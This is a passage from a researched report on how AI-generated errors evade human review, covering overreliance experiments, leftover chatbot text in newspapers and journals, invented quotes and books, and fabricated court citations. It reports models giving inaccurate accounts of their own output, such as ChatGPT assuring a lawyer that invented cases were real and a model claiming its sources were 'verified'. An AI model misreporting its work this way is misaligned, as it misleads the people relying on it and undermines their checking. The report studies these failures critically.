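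Highlighting the evidence for an answer has a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlights linking each answer to the supporting facts in the question made students faster at checking and better at recognizing correct answers. But the highlights also made them more inclined to believe that an answer was correct, which is a disadvantage when the answer is wrong.

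Forcing people to think before they approve a draft has given better results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system first produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest went straight to the draft. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse.

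Participants nevertheless thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful. A company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably pick the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier research in which the checks that reduced overreliance most also tended to frustrate people, so a check that works in an hour-long experiment may not keep working over months of daily use.

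Training is another common proposal, but in the one relevant trial, a model's errors still misled trained physicians. Sánchez describes 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course may still have helped, but the trial couldn't show whether it did because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

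Giving each reviewer fewer drafts should help too, if the extra time goes into checking. None of these experiments varied the number of drafts, so none measured the gain. The closest evidence is in Naito's paper, where patent examiners made worse decisions when they had less time per application.

### Do people check at all?

Source links can help only if people open them. Kim and colleagues gave 308 participants eight questions each, four of which came with links. Of these participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions. Overall, participants opened a source about 26% of the time when links were provided.

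When the model was wrong and people opened a source, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant, compared with 76% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may exist because careful people open more links.

Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study checked more. When they saw no uncertainty display, they opened links on 56% of questions and ran a web search on 34%. The questions were medical, and the screen displayed the search tool prominently. Several participants said they checked because a chatbot had misled them before. They were paid to answer questions in an online study, so the figures are a poor guide to how often employees check a draft at work. An employee may know the subject well enough to check without looking anything up, or may have many other drafts to read.

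Official rules tend to assume that reviewers check the output. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, finds that regulators and professional bodies treat the clinician's verification as the central safeguard. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters a patient's record. But *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that research on scribes has mostly measured time and workload, and hasn't established whether clinicians review the notes or catch the errors in them.

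They propose training new doctors on simulated consultations with planted errors and recording how many each trainee finds. A hospital could test its working clinicians in a similar way if the software stops any planted error they miss from reaching a patient or a medical record. Twenty planted errors would be enough to distinguish the two reviewers in the letters example, who catch 80% and 35% of wrong drafts, since they would typically find 16 and 7.

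## How do a chatbot's own remarks end up in print?

On 12 November 2025, Dawn, a leading Pakistani newspaper, printed a report on October's car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write an "even snappier" version. Spotting this error took no knowledge of the subject, unlike most of the errors that researchers plant in drafts.

A chatbot's reply often mixes the text the user asked for with remarks to the user. These remarks can end up in print when a person copies the whole reply into an article and forgets to cut them. A program that posts replies straight to a website can also publish the model's refusals and notes along with the content.

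### Copying too much

Chatbots commonly end a reply with an offer of more help, so someone who asks for a rewritten article and copies the whole reply also copies the offer. KGTV's *Fact or Fiction* quotes in full the chatbot text left in Dawn's report, including the closing question about whether to go ahead with the snappier version. In Dawn's *Regret* (2025), printed the day after the report, the editor acknowledged that someone had edited it with AI in violation of the paper's policy. Dawn deleted the passage from its website but couldn't change the printed copies.

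In May 2026, the Telegraph published an article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping. About halfway down, a paragraph introduced "two additional subheads" meant to maintain an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". The newspaper removed the paragraph shortly after publication and declined to comment, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). Presumably somebody had asked a chatbot for more subheadings and pasted in its introduction along with them. If that happened late in the process, an editor could already have read the whole article.

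In July 2026 Bristol Live, a British local news site, made the same mistake in a Facebook post. At the end of the post, the chatbot had written that the user "didn't include specific instructions", so it had rewritten the story in the style of their previous tasks. Somebody had apparently been pasting stories into the same conversation and this time hadn't typed a request. Commenters pointed out the passage, and it has since disappeared from the post.

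In an odder case, also from July, a Marie Claire Australia article about the new film of *The Odyssey* included a paragraph that described a version as "a little tighter and more magazine-style" and explained why "embracing his villain era" sounded more natural than another phrase. An earlier paragraph about the same character used neither phrase, so somebody had probably kept revising the sentence after the chatbot's suggestion but left its comment in the article.

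The magazine's publisher, Are Media, said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which its policy allows, and that there had been no breach. The leftover text was the chatbot's reply, but Are Media, like many reports of these cases, called it an "AI prompt", which means the text a user types.

Dawn's policy forbade this use of AI and Are Media's allowed it, yet both published a chatbot's remarks. Rules about when staff may use a model don't ensure that anyone reads the article after the model's last change. Are Media also said that its team commissions, edits and publishes the magazine's content. That may well be true, but an editor who finishes before the final chatbot output is pasted in hasn't reviewed that output.

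### Publishing whatever the model returns

In January 2024, shoppers on Amazon found products whose titles were apologies for being unable to fulfil a request that went against OpenAI's use policy. The sellers were most likely listing products in bulk. A seller with thousands of products can write a program that sends each one's details to a model, asks for a title and puts the reply in the title field. If the model refuses, the refusal becomes the title unless the program checks for refusals. A person pasting in the title by hand would probably have noticed the apology.

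An April 2026 article on Space Daily, a space news site, opened with a different kind of remark, which Tobitt reproduces. The model wrote that it had "all the verified sources I need" and would now write the article with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks". Models that search first and write later often produce a short note about what comes next, and a program that saves everything from the last step will save the note too. The number of links probably came from the instructions for the article, and the phrase "real, verified URLs" suggests that somebody was worried about fabricated ones. However, a model's claim that its sources are verified can be false, like anything else it writes.

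Space Daily's owner, Brown Brothers Media, was publishing many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across its sites, by the count in Dupré and Christian's *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (2026). That volume makes automatic publication plausible but doesn't prove it. Eight full-time editors could read 5,000 articles a month at 15 minutes each, and a person could have pasted the note by hand. The company later said that human editors now review and approve articles before publication. Dupré and Christian's *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) reports that it had stopped publishing by the end of September, at least temporarily.

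Such text can take months to come to light, even on a site with a large audience. The technology site Futurism reported the opening sentence of Space Daily's article in September, about five months after the article's date. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reports that Space Daily was by then getting an estimated ten million page views a month.

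### Searching scholarly papers for chatbot phrases

Scholarly papers are easier to search for leftover chatbot text than news sites, because large databases index their full text and most papers stay online. Interest in such searches grew in March 2024, when readers noticed that the introduction to a paper on lithium batteries in an Elsevier journal began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Readers then found a surgical case report in which an "AI language model" apologised for having no access to patient data. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024) noted on 20 March that both papers were still online and unchanged. The journals later retracted both. The notice for the case report said that the use of AI broke the journal's policy but was not the reason for the retraction.

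Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, keeps a list of papers that contain such phrases. The list draws on a search strategy by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library put the list at about 100 papers.

Academ-AI is a larger collection. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) describes its first 500 examples. Glynn, who created the collection, searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots and added papers from Retraction Watch's list, so the two totals overlap. He then examined each result by hand and excluded those where the context justified the phrase, which left 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. The table shows the share of these 500 papers with each sign, and many had more than one.

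| Sign of a chatbot | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|
| "I" or "my", referring to the chatbot | 55.2% |
| Mention of its last update or knowledge cutoff | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or similar | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult more recent sources | 20.6% |
| "You", addressed to the user | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response", a button label in early versions of ChatGPT | 11.6% |
| Describing itself as a language model | 8.6% |
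| Apology for lacking access to data | 8.6% |

About a fifth of the papers came from major publishers, including 41 conference papers from the engineering society IEEE. Many of the others appeared in obscure journals, some without a valid registration number, and probably not all of these journals do much editing.

Glynn nevertheless finds that the journals in his collection have higher fees and citation scores than others in the same indexes, and he calls it a paradox that better-paid journals make these mistakes. Journal size may explain much of this. Among journals in the citation index he used, a typical one in his collection published 363 documents in 2023, compared with 42 for the rest. A journal that publishes nearly nine times as many papers has more chances to let a bad one through, even if its editors are just as careful. The comparison also leaves out most of the collection, since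 only 82 of the 449 articles appeared in journals the index covers.

By November 2024, only 15 of the 500 papers (3%) had been corrected or retracted. Journals retracted six, formally corrected five and changed five without saying so; one paper counts twice because it was changed silently and later formally corrected. The retractions and formal corrections took a median of 104 days. Four of the five formally corrected papers still broke the publisher's rules on declaring AI use. One journal disclosed the use of AI in a review of a possible COVID-19 treatment by publishing a separate notice, but left the chatbot's reference to its "last knowledge update" in the article.

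The 3% may somewhat underestimate how often journals act. Some papers were recent, so their journals had had little time to respond. If a journal quietly deleted the phrase within days, its paper might also never have entered the collection.

### What does a leftover phrase prove?

A leftover phrase is strong evidence that nobody closely read that passage in its final form. It doesn't show that the rest of the article is false. For example, two papers in Glynn's collection contained the words "regenerate response", which their authors had copied from ChatGPT's screen.

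One was a study of teaching methods in the journal PLOS ONE, where the words appeared in the reference list. That led to a check of the whole list, which found that 18 of the 76 references apparently did not exist. The journal retracted the paper. The other was a study of a bladder treatment in the journal Toxins. Its authors said they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some newly added content and had overlooked the button label in their haste. The journal removed the label from the paper but did not retract it.

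The Toxins case also makes it harder to say who was careless. If the authors added the passage after peer review, the reviewers never saw it, and the mistake belongs to the authors and whoever prepared the final version. In the PLOS ONE case, nobody noticed the missing sources during peer review, copyediting or typesetting. Glynn asks what else reviewers and editors are overlooking if they miss a phrase as plain as "as of my last knowledge update". Finding such a phrase is a good reason to check the rest of the paper. But Glynn did not check the other claims in the 500 papers he collected, so we can't tell from his collection how often those claims are wrong.

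### Why the counts are minimums

Gray's *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024) reports that by March 2024 searchers had found a few dozen papers containing a chatbot's own remarks, out of several million published each year. If journals publish three million papers a year, even 500 such papers over two years would be only about one in 12,000. But a search finds only papers that still contain a phrase the searcher thought to look for. An author can delete the chatbot's opening sentence in a few seconds. The phrases also change as the products do, so a search for "regenerate response" finds nothing from a chatbot that has no such button.

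The number of papers containing some model-written text is certainly much higher. Gray cites an analysis in which automatic detectors flagged about 3% of computer science preprints in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and over 7% at the peak in late 2023. If the 2019 detections were false alarms, the rise suggests that a model wrote a substantial part of about one preprint in 25. This estimate doesn't give the number of unreviewed papers either, because detectors make mistakes and many authors surely read what the model wrote.

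News organisations have released unread articles that contained no chatbot remarks. In 2025 an executive at Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, said the company was testing articles "entirely created by AI" that had "not been editorially reviewed". Tobitt reports that the broadcaster VRT News had discovered the practice through inconsistencies in the invented journalists' profiles. A search for leftover chatbot phrases would probably have missed these articles.

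A count is only a minimum if somebody removes the false hits, as Glynn did by hand. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* describes a database search in which one telltale phrase appeared 136 times in 2022. The search couldn't exclude papers that quote chatbots to study them, and it covered more than peer-reviewed articles. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so careless copying from it is unlikely to explain most of the 136.

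### Why a phrase filter is not enough

A publisher could easily use software to search every draft for known chatbot phrases. The benefit depends on what happens to the drafts it finds. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 articles without review, of which 10 contain leftover chatbot text and 100 contain a fabrication. If the software deletes the phrases, all 100 fabrications still go out, and readers lose a sign that might have made them suspicious. If it holds back the 10 articles for a person to read, the reviewer can stop at most 10 of the fabrications, and at least 90 still go out unreviewed.

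The same problem arises when authors do the filtering themselves. Light proofreading can remove a chatbot's remarks, but finding an invented reference means looking up every source. Glynn expects that as the telltale phrases become better known, unscrupulous authors will disguise the text without checking it. He points out that if the PLOS ONE authors had left out the button label when copying, the 18 missing references might never have been discovered.

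## How did invented quotes, books and facts get past editors?

The Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list that recommended *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir and *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee. Both are real novelists, but they never wrote those books. The list contained no leftover chatbot text, so someone would have had to look up the titles to discover the error, and no editor at the newspaper read the list.

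### Nobody checked

Freelance writer Marco Buscaglia produced the list for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. King Features put the list in a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index". The Sun-Times' circulation department bought the supplement to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

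Each buyer trusted the seller to have checked the work. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the newspaper's owner says nobody at the company reviewed the section. The owner had not usually reviewed inserts from King Features, because it assumed the supplier had an editorial process. King Features had a strict policy against using AI, but Buscaglia hadn't told King Features he was using it. Bauder (2025) reports in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing his work.

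Even a small check would probably have stopped the list. Ten of the fifteen titles were fake, so an editor who looked up two at random would have had a 90% chance of picking at least one fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the same supplement on 15 May, three days before the Sun-Times. According to Ragan, the discovery began with a book blogger who posted a photograph of the list on the evening of 19 May. The Atlantic later found invented quotes, experts and citations elsewhere in the supplement, according to eWeek.

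Nobody at the Sun-Times was responsible for checking the supplement, but the Danish newspaper Politiken required a person to check and approve AI output. It also had its own tool for writing fact boxes from its archive. In May 2025 somebody instead used a general AI tool to make a fact box about an author, and nobody checked the result, which was wrong about his prizes and books. Tobitt quotes the editor-in-chief admitting that this broke the paper's guidelines.

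Brown Brothers Media, the owner of Space Daily, also published AI-generated articles under the names of invented people. Co-owner Justin Brown told Futurism that until May 2026 the company's sites used bylines that did not belong to real people, some with false credentials. He called this wrong and said the company had stopped. Futurism found that the sites still appeared to publish fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team". A false byline makes an unreviewed article harder to check, because a reader who doubts a claim can't ask the author about it or look at the author's record.

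With fake freelancers, editors often do read the articles but are deceived about who wrote them. In 2025 Wired, Business Insider and several other publications removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", whose stories named people that Press Gazette could not trace. Wired admitted that it had skipped its proper fact-check and senior edit. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, removed an article by "Daniel Robson" after it failed to resolve doubts about his identity, although it had spent nearly a month editing the piece with him. Its editor told Press Gazette that Robson's bylines in other Canadian publications had reassured him. The Ottawa Citizen, which had also published Robson, now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person. This rule might have stopped Robson but not Buscaglia, who is a real person.

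### Editors read the text and missed the error

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the technology site CNET published 77 short financial explainers drafted by an in-house AI system. Editors prepared the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After an outside complaint about errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 (53%).

Most of the corrections may have been minor. The editor-in-chief said that a small number of articles needed substantial correction, and that others had problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording, though a transposed number can be a serious mistake in an article about interest. The audit found only the errors left after review, so it doesn't show what share the editors caught. It covered 77 articles, about 1% of what CNET published in that period, and had no comparison group. An equally strict audit of explainers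 written by hand would have found some errors too.

Invented quotes are especially hard for an editor to notice, because editors have long relied on reporters to copy quotes accurately.

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" who should resign that night. He hadn't said it. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, did not check it. The summary was also inaccurate. In the speech that the Times now quotes, Poilievre said voters should be able to petition to remove a member who changes parties.

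The New York Times printed the invented quote on page A7 and left it online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The correction came 16 days after a reader publicly questioned the quote in a 15 April reply to the reporter's social media post, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*.

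Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, wanted exact passages from a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. By his account, he first tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, which refused to process the post because it described harassment. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. Edwards, who was working while ill, mistook the paraphrase for a quotation and used it without checking it against the post.

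The Danish newspaper Berlingske published invented quotes and experts in May 2026 after a journalist used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article. The tool never received that article, so it made up the experts and quotes.

In all three cases the writer worked from a model's output instead of the original source, and any editor who read the article was one step further from that source. Searching the speech, the blog post or the old article for the quoted words would have exposed the problem in seconds, but reading the finished article more carefully probably would not have.

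### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is true, came out on 12 May 2026. Within a week, the New York Times reported that it contained quotes made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 faulty quotes. Some of these were real remarks with errors. One was credited to the wrong source, and another included a few words that the speaker never said.

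Rosenbaum says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He says editors and proofreaders caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. He also says that AI "fixed" some quotes during the 15 months of editing. If it did, a quote could have been accurate when an editor checked it and wrong by the time the book went to the printer, so checking quotes early wouldn't have been enough.

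The editors did challenge citations, but they can't have traced many of the quotes back to their sources. The book has more than 400 citations. Suppose it also has about 400 quotes, 26 of them bad. An editor who traced 20 at random would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one bad quote, and a 94% chance with 40. Finding one invented quote in a book about truth would presumably have led somebody to check the rest. The five rounds of reading for style and argument took far more work than tracing 40 quotes would have, but that kind of reading is poorly suited to catching invented quotes.

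Reviewers who know the material well can also miss errors. The newspaper company McClatchy uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences, and the original reporters have to review each version. In April 2026, the Sacramento Bee published one of these versions, about sexual assault allegations against a politician. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers and that the reporters had missed this. The newspaper removed the sentence without printing a correction. McClatchy disputes that it was an error, saying that its journalists confirmed the article was factual and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

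If CJR is right, the reporters resemble clinicians who check a scribe's note of their own consultation. They knew the facts and still let the sentence through. Reviewing the text also added to their work instead of replacing some of their writing, because the text wouldn't have existed without the tool.

### Released after failing tests

In the cases so far, the publisher apparently didn't know about the errors when it released the text, but The Washington Post knew that its AI podcasts often fell short of its standards. "Your Personal Podcast", which it announced on 10 December 2025, turns the newspaper's articles into an audio programme for each listener. Tani (2025) obtained the results of the internal tests and reported them in *‘Iterate through’*. In three rounds, testers judged between 68% and 84% of the scripts unpublishable. The internal review concluded that more small changes to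 the model's instructions were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a label warning of possible errors, and fixing the remaining problems later.

After the release, staff found misattributed and invented quotes, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. They also found mispronounced words, and many of the 68–84% of scripts that failed probably did so over faults that small. The Post had told testers to fail any script they had doubts about, because it wanted a full list of problems. The share of scripts that contained a fabrication is unknown. Even so, testers judged that only 16–32% of the scripts met the newspaper's own standard.

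Personalised output takes much more work to review. An article takes the same time to edit whether a hundred people read it or a million, but a separate script for each listener needs a separate reading. If 10,000 people each received a different five-minute episode every day, listening to them all would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 editors working full days. The label leaves the checking to listeners, who would have to find the original article to learn that a quote is wrong.

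The Post defended the release as ordinary product development. A spokesperson said the podcasts were in beta, an early public version, and that products launch fully only if customers like them. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the newspaper planned to continue. In May 2026 its chief technology officer was still discussing the podcasts as an experiment in an interview for Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026). Public testing is a reasonable way to find out whether people want a feature, but it is a poor check on accuracy because customers can like a podcast without noticing that a quote in it is invented.

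By contrast, according to Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), the Guardian's Chris Moran said the newspaper had not built a public chatbot on its archive, partly because nobody would edit the answers or be accountable for them as people are for its journalism.

Politico's contract with its journalists' union required the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would materially affect jobs. It also required human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico put AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its homepage without human editing. It also gave paying subscribers a tool that generated 500-word policy reports citing its journalists' work, and no editor saw these reports. The union filed grievances that August. According to Talking Biz News, the union said that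 one summary used "criminal migrants", a phrase the newsroom's style guide forbids, and that Politico quietly removed errors instead of correcting them openly.

An arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that both products had broken the contract. He found factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports, according to a union statement, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI, as used in these cases, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" when accuracy is the baseline. NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reports that Politico later agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the summaries.

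The ruling enforces a promise in Politico's contract with its staff. It doesn't require publishers in general to review what a model writes, and a newspaper without such a contract could release the same summaries. The grievances also took 15 months to reach a decision, and the convention was long over by then.

### Corrections, dismissals and new rules

Newsrooms responded differently once the errors became public. The table lists the responses that newsrooms or the press reported, so it may omit some private measures.

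| Publisher | Published text | Writer | New rule or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Sun-Times | Removed from the digital edition | Dropped by King Features | Standards team and newsroom editors review licensed content |
| Politiken | Corrected | No penalty reported | Review of its AI guidelines |
| CNET | 41 articles corrected | No penalty reported | Paused the tool and made the AI label clearer |
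| New York Times | Corrected | No penalty reported | None reported |
| Ars Technica | Editor's note and apology | Fired | AI must not extract or summarise material attributed to a named source |
| Berlingske | Seven paragraphs removed, two quotes corrected | Suspended | None reported |

King Features, Politiken, Ars Technica and Berlingske already had rules that the people involved broke. Another rule of the same kind may therefore do little unless somebody checks whether writers follow it. The Sun-Times added a check, while Ars Technica banned the step that caused its error. If reporters obey the ban, they take every quote from the original source, and editors have fewer false quotes to catch.

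Dismissal makes the writer bear some of the consequences of the error, which gives other writers a stronger reason to check their work. How much stronger depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Buscaglia wrote that he wasn't sure his career would recover, but two thirds of the books on the list he supplied were fake. A writer with one altered quote in fifty articles runs a much smaller risk of being caught.

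### Does it matter who wrote the words?

Some editors think the use of AI is itself a reason to reject an article. In June 2026 the Sydney Morning Herald removed an opinion article by Cath Ellis, an academic who had used AI to draft it from 40,000 words of her own material. In August the Financial Times added a notice to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a longer draft. The newspaper's code bans AI from the writing process.

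The Wall Street Journal took a different view less than two weeks after the Financial Times' notice. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI to write a column criticising the US Treasury's plan to buy back bonds, without disclosing it. He said he had rejected some of the AI's suggestions and that the message was his. Paul Gigot, the newspaper's opinion editor, defended the column. He judges a contributor's article by whether it reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He said nobody could doubt that this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

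Gigot is right that a ban on AI can exclude sound work. Tobitt mentions no fabrication in the Hausmann, Ellis and Druckenmiller articles. But an article can express its author's real opinion and still contain false statements. Rosenbaum's argument was his own, and 26 of the quotes that supported it were faulty. So Gigot's two questions can't replace fact-checking, and he doesn't claim in his statement that they do. An editor who knows that an author used a model on the text has a reason to trace its quotes and figures to their sources, which is an argument for asking authors to disclose AI use even where it is allowed.

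### How common are these errors?

Press Gazette's list of AI mistakes in journalism contains dozens of cases, but it can't show how often AI-assisted articles are wrong, because nobody has counted the accurate ones. Thirty faulty articles would be a bad record out of 1,000 but a very good one out of a million.

For a few cases, both the number of faulty pieces and the total number of pieces are known. One is CNET, which corrected 41 of 77 articles. Another is the newsletter of Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and executive who wrote about journalism. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), whose author was one of the people misquoted, reports that a freelance reporter found AI-generated or otherwise invented quotes in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts, or 28%. Vandermeersch had summarised reports with chatbots and written from the summaries. His employer, the publisher Mediahuis,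 suspended him.

Neither figure is a good estimate for AI-assisted journalism as a whole. Both audits began because somebody had already found errors, so they covered writers and tools with an unusually bad record. The Post's failure rates don't have that problem, but they include doubtful scripts and minor faults, and they are for drafts that no editor had corrected.

A proper estimate would require tracing every quote and fact in a random sample of AI-assisted articles to its source, and doing the same for articles written without AI. The AI-assisted articles would be difficult to sample because many writers don't disclose that they used a model.

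The list also leaves out every error that nobody noticed. Errors are more likely to be noticed when they concern people who read the article or have fans who do. In January 2025 the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar published an article recommending five novels, and one of the novelists noticed that it got his plot wrong. He asked ChatGPT about his book and received a similar description. The magazine's publisher later confirmed that AI had written the article. A wrong figure in an explainer about savings accounts may stay online for years, because it doesn't concern a particular person who would recognise the mistake.

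People also invent facts and misquote others without using a language model. Jayson Blair at the New York Times and Stephen Glass at the New Republic fabricated stories long before chatbots existed, and ordinary slips are far more common than fraud. The Reuters Institute's summary of its 2026 conference on AI and news at first credited one speaker's words to another, and its correction doesn't mention AI. When the chief executive of the Sun-Times' owner published a long apology for the reading list, the apology misidentified the comics that the newspaper buys from King Features and also had to be corrected.

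## What follows when invented citations reach courts, official reports and journals?

A citation is one of the easiest claims in a document to check. It names an author, a title and a place of publication, so a reader with a search engine or a legal database can usually find out within minutes whether the work exists. If a finished document cites a work that doesn't exist, very probably nobody checked. A citation to a real work is weaker evidence about whether anyone reviewed the document, because the work may not support the claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider this problem more common than invented citations and harder to detect.

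### Lawyers, litigants and judges

The first prominent court case was Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injured knee. One of his lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and relied on decisions that the airline's lawyers couldn't find. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated decisions for the case.

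Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such rulings from courts around the world. He normally includes a case only if the court itself found or implied that somebody relied on material a model had invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at about 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 8 May 2026 he had 1,398. By 10 October he had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

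The database grew by about 5.3 cases a day between December and May and by about 5.1 a day between May and October. In 2025 the average had been under two a day. The rate may have levelled off, but it hasn't clearly fallen. The dates are rough, since Charlotin sometimes adds older decisions and a ruling can come months after the filing. A judge who is tired of the subject may also ignore an invented case without writing about it.

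The 50 most recent entries in May covered about two weeks. Of these, 28 concerned people who represented themselves, 18 concerned lawyers, two concerned judges and one concerned an arbitrator. In the remaining entry, it was unclear who had used the material. Nine of the 18 lawyers had to pay between $1,000 and $17,200, with a median of $2,500. None of the 28 people without a lawyer had to pay, and most got a warning. More lawyers may have paid later, because several still had to explain themselves to the court.

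Some penalties are much heavier. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over at least 46 fabrications, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the lawyer then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

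The typical fine probably deters few people by itself. If two hours of checking would cost $600 and the only risk is a $2,500 fine, a lawyer who skips the check saves money on average as long as the chance of a fine is below 24%. A referral to the bar, or an order to show the ruling to the client, may worry a lawyer more.

Courts can also disagree about who should have checked. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

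Large, well-staffed firms make these errors too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in the United States, said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing, according to a New York Times report cited by Zhao and colleagues.

Lawyers who use specialist software still need to look up each case. Three of the lawyers' entries in the May sample list LexisNexis or CoCounsel legal research products instead of a general chatbot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in such tools, even though they search a database of real cases before answering. The study also counted answers that misdescribed real cases, so the rate for invented cases is lower.

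Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested how often eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT invented cases, using about 100 legal drafting requests and checking more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. Documents in the test averaged about ten citations, so if each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, about half of the documents would contain at least one invented citation. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives courts more to check.

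### Invented cases in judges' own orders

Opposing lawyers and the judge are supposed to catch what a careless lawyer misses, but this protection can fail on both sides at once. Amir (June 2026) reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* that a judge had removed the lawyers after finding that both sides were using AI.

Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. In the summer of 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. In October they told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their courts' usual checks.

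An error does more harm in a court order than in a lawyer's brief because an order binds people as soon as the court issues it. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used invented material. The Supreme Court also imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on four decisions and a scholarly work that did not exist.

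Some courts now place extra requirements on filings. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas, Brantley Starr, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

American lawyers already vouch for their legal arguments when they sign a federal filing, so for them a certificate mostly repeats an existing duty. It could do more for people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. The growth of Charlotin's database shows that such rules haven't ended the problem. Measuring how many invented cases they have prevented would require comparing similar courts with and without the rule.

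### Reports for governments

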